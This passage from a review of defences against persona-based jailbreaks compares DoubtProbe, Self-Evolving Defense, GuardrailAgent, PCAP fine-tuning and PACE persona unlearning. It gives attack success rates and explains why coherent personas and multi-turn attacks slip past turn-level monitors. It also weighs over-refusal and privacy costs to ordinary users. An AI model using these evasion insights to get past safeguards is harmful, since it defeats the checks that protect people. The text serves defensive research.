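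This works very well on requests hidden in code, where it cut attack success on Qwen2.5-72B from 15.2% to 0.1%. It works much less well on personas. Success with DAN prompts fell only from 42.8% to 24.9%, the highest remaining rate for any type of attack in the main tests. A persona prompt is coherent prose, so both the character and the request can survive reconstruction, leaving no mismatch to find. The reconstruction check alone barely changed the DAN rate (42.3%), while only asking a model whether the prompt looked harmful lowered it to 32.6%. Most of the protection against personas therefore came from this direct judgement, which a good persona is meant to mislead.

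The researchers also let three automated attackers revise their prompts against the full system, and the attackers succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals. But DoubtProbe checks each prompt separately, so like any turn-level monitor, it can miss attacks spread over several turns.

DoubtProbe wrongly refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests chosen because they looked suspicious. The rate for ordinary instructions was 6.8% when Llama-3.1-70B replaced Qwen. The checks run while the model is writing its reply, so they added only about 5% to the response time, though this was measured on just ten prompts. The user can't see any of the reply until the checks finish, and the operator pays for the extra model calls.

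### Learning from attacks that succeed

If attackers keep changing their approach, the defence can change too. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a fixed guard that nearly eliminates an unchanging attack can still fail in about one episode in three once the attacker adapts. Llama Guard 3 reduced the success of plain harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 25.9% to 2.8%. But X-Teaming, an attack that revises its prompts in response to the model's replies, succeeded 39.9% of the time despite the guard. It succeeded 35.2% of the time against SafeHarbor, a defence that looks up stored safety rules.

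That comparison slightly overstates the effect of adaptation, because X-Teaming differs from a plain request in other ways too. It succeeded 50% of the time with no defence, so the guards did stop some attacks. The one-in-three figure also comes from a single target model. On GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, X-Teaming succeeded against the same two defences 10% to 16% of the time.

Self-Evolving Defense (SED) learns from its failures without retraining the model:

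1. When a request arrives, SED finds the three stored policies closest to it in meaning, with at most two from the same family, and adds them to the system prompt along with the more general rules above them.
2. The model carries out the task.
3. A judge, which is the same model in a separate call, reads the full record and decides whether the result was harmful.
4. If it was, SED stores the record and writes new policies from it, stating when each applies, what to look for and how to respond.
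5. SED merges duplicate policies and groups related ones under a general rule.

A policy leaves out the wording of the attack behind it, so in principle a rule learned from an attack with a nurse persona could also work against one with a novelist persona. An ablation supports this idea. Storing successful attacks unchanged reduced the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, another adaptive attack, from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning them into policies reduced it to 28.1%, and grouping the policies reduced it to 17.8%. But SED still retrieves policies by similarity, so a long and unfamiliar persona could lead it to retrieve the wrong ones.

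The benefit varied a lot between models:

| Attack and target | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| X-Teaming, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, GLM-5.2 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| X-Teaming, GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Kimi K3 | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| X-Teaming, Kimi K3 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

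SED started each test with no policies, so it offered little protection against the first attacks. In a separate run on GLM-5.2, X-Teaming's cumulative success rate was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% when the researchers stopped SED from learning after 100 harmful behaviours, and 9.4% when it kept learning. Most of the protection therefore lasted without further updates. However, SED faced the same attack method throughout each test, which gave it time to learn that method's patterns. Le and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse against attacks very different from those it has already encountered.

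SED can also block legitimate tasks. Some of these tasks include a step that looks harmful in isolation, and when the judge marked such a task as harmful, the resulting policy blocked similar ones. On one set of harmless agent tasks, policies learned from attacks raised the refusal rate from 0% to 5.1%.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) checks both the prompt and the reply. The system compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks, then with summaries of attack strategies from published research. If the prompt passes, the system compares the reply with stored examples of harmful replies. It updates its stores from new datasets and papers, and adds any prompt that the first check missed but the reply check caught.

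With ChatGLM3-6B as the target model, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of attacks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. GuardrailAgent caught every prompt that used either of two well-known fixed personas, but only 70% to 91% of attacks from TAP and PAIR, two related methods that keep rewriting the prompt. Inventing new identities is more like these methods than like pasting in a fixed persona such as DAN.

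When the system started with empty stores, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. But it can learn from a missed prompt only if the reply check catches the resulting reply. The prompt check missed 13.7% of the attacks that had definitely produced harmful replies. The reply check caught only 15.9% of those misses, so the system would learn from about one in six of them.

Replacing words with synonyms helped more attacks get past the first comparison with the stored prompts, but overall detection improved slightly, possibly because the new wording made the attack strategy more obvious. Synonyms don't change the speaker or the story, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the defence would detect an attack that uses a new identity.

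Unusually, GuardrailAgent's test set of 1,000 harmless prompts includes 100 role-play prompts. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of the full set. The researchers don't give a separate rate for role-play, but it could be as high as 16% if all the wrongly flagged prompts were role-play. Checking the prompt took 6.8 seconds on average, checking the reply took another 3.6 seconds, and running both checks cost about $0.009 per query.

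### Training on many identities

A defence in the system prompt can fade during a conversation, as sometimes happened with Collu and colleagues' panel of experts. Training, by contrast, changes the model itself. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (PCAP) fine-tuned three small models on 300 successful PCAP prompts, six for each of 50 goals. The models learned to refuse and to name the goal and the tactics they recognised.

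The researchers then tested the models on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and 400 harmless ones from Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. They also reran PCAP with three different attacking models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | PCAP success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 146 → 396 | 8 → 34 | 100% → 34–76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 107 → 346 | 1 → 2 | 100% → 97–100% |
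| Qwen 3.5 9B | 104 → 396 | 6 → 23 | 49–91% → 8–31% |

After training, Llama refused more than three times as many HarmBench requests as before. PCAP still succeeded nearly every time, but it needed about three to four times as many queries. A higher HarmBench refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle varied personas. Granite and Qwen became much harder to attack, but Granite's rate of needless refusals rose from 2% to 8.5%. The training data contained no harmless examples, and the researchers expect that adding some would reduce needless refusals.

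The new attacks apparently pursued the same 50 goals that appeared in the training data, so the models may have learned to recognise the goals as well as the personas. There is some evidence of broader learning. One of the three attackers, Granite 3.3 8B, had contributed no training prompts, yet its success rate against the fine-tuned Granite model fell from 100% to 34%, the largest drop for any attacker on that model. A better test would use both new goals and new kinds of persona.

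### Removing a persona from the model

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, take almost the opposite approach and train a model so that it can no longer adopt a particular persona. They worked with five: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Their method, PACE, has the model answer the same questions as the unwanted persona and as a desirable counterpart, such as respectful instead of impolite. The average difference in activations gives a direction for the persona. Training then minimises

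$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max(0,\ s_i^{t} - s_i^{c} + m) + \lambda\,(1 - \cos\theta_i)\Big]$$

Here $s_i^t$ measures how far the model's state points in the persona's direction just before it answers question $i$, when the instructions request the unwanted persona, and $s_i^c$ is the same measure when they request its counterpart. The first term pushes $s_i^t$ below $s_i^c$ by a margin $m$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, reduces $\theta_i$, the angle between the rest of the two states, so that the model still gives a sensible answer. PACE changes the model's weights permanently, so unlike activation capping, it doesn't have to run every time the model generates text.

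The researchers scored forgetting from 0 (the persona dominates the reply) to 100 (no trace of it remains). On Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the persona instruction in place for five turns and added four scripted follow-up questions. The score stayed between 94.5 and 99.5 for the sycophantic persona and between 86.5 and 92.0 for the hallucinating one. It never fell below 98 for the other three personas.

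An attacking model then made five attempts per question, revising its approach after each reply, and the researchers scored the reply that showed the most of the persona. The sycophantic score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 and the hallucinating score from 90.5 to 70.5, so the attacker could still bring out some of both personas. The evil persona scored 91.5, the apathetic 99 and the impolite 100. Taking the worst of five replies would lower the scores somewhat even if the attacker had repeated the same attempt each time.

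The five-turn result shows that an unlearned persona doesn't easily return when the user keeps asking for it. But each edit removes only one persona, and an attacker who switches would ask for a different one. The study measured how much of the persona appeared and didn't measure whether the model gave out prohibited information. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing one of the four personas reported in the main results lowered the average score on general ability tests by about three to five points.

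### What the tests covered

| Defence | Identity changes within a conversation | Adaptive attacker | Harmless role changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifiers | Possible, but not reported | Yes, paid human attackers | Not separately from ordinary traffic |
| ChatGPT's safety summaries | Not reported | Not reported | Not separately from everyday chats |
| OpenAI's account reviews | No published test | No published test | No published test |
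| DoubtProbe | No, single prompts only | Yes, three automated attacks | No |
| SED | Not reported | Yes, two automated attacks | No |
| GuardrailAgent | No | Partly, with synonyms and added instructions | 100 role-play prompts, but no changes of role |
| Fine-tuning on PCAP prompts | No, separate searches | Yes, renewed PCAP attacks | No |
| PACE | No, the same persona for five turns | Yes, five attempts per question | No |

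The exchange classifiers have the best evidence, because people spent many hours attacking them using any identity they chose, and because they check the content the attacker wants. SED is the most promising of the defences that learn, although its advantage was often small on two of the three models. DoubtProbe's reconstruction check looks the least suited to this problem, since an attacker can switch identities without hiding or scrambling the request.

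### What wider monitoring costs ordinary users

At the reported error rates, GuardrailAgent would wrongly flag about 160 of every 10,000 harmless requests, DoubtProbe would wrongly flag 160 to 220, and the fine-tuned Granite model would refuse about 850. Anthropic's production classifiers would refuse about 5 of every 10,000 requests of any kind, and some of those refused would presumably be harmful. The rates come from different sets of requests, and Anthropic's classifiers cover a much narrower range of subjects, so they have fewer chances to make a mistake.

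The refusal rate can also be low on average but high for a few people. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the comparison classifiers did. A chemistry teacher would therefore probably be refused more often than the 0.05% average. A teacher who asked the model to play a student and then an examiner might be refused even more often if the monitor treated role changes as suspicious.

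Mistakes can do more lasting harm when monitoring extends across sessions. If a reply classifier misjudges a novelist's scene about a poisoning, the novelist loses one answer, but if a system records the scene as a sign of danger, the novelist may get guarded answers in later conversations without knowing why. OpenAI limits this risk by restricting what its safety summaries cover and how long it keeps them. It also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. But crime novelists aren't typical users, and the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors.

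Shared accounts are a particular problem. A nurse, her teenage son and his grandmother may all use one account, and a monitor designed for a single user would detect an identity that keeps changing. A note about one person's crisis could affect the answers another receives, and might reveal the crisis to them. Banning the account would remove all three. OpenAI lets parents link their own accounts to their teenagers', which helps families who set up separate accounts, but it doesn't explain in its two posts how it treats people who share one.

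Account reviews also mean that staff may read conversations about someone's health or marriage. OpenAI restricts reviewers' access, allows appeals against its decisions and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. These are reasonable limits, but users have to trust that they work. Other designs need less personal data. An exchange classifier needs only the current conversation, and GuardrailAgent can run without storing prompts or replies, though it then can't learn from the attacks it misses.

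The case for tracking users across sessions is therefore strongest where one missed attack could kill people. A bakery that wants to keep its rye bread recipe secret can instead check each reply for the recipe's quantities, without finding out whether the customer is really a nurse.
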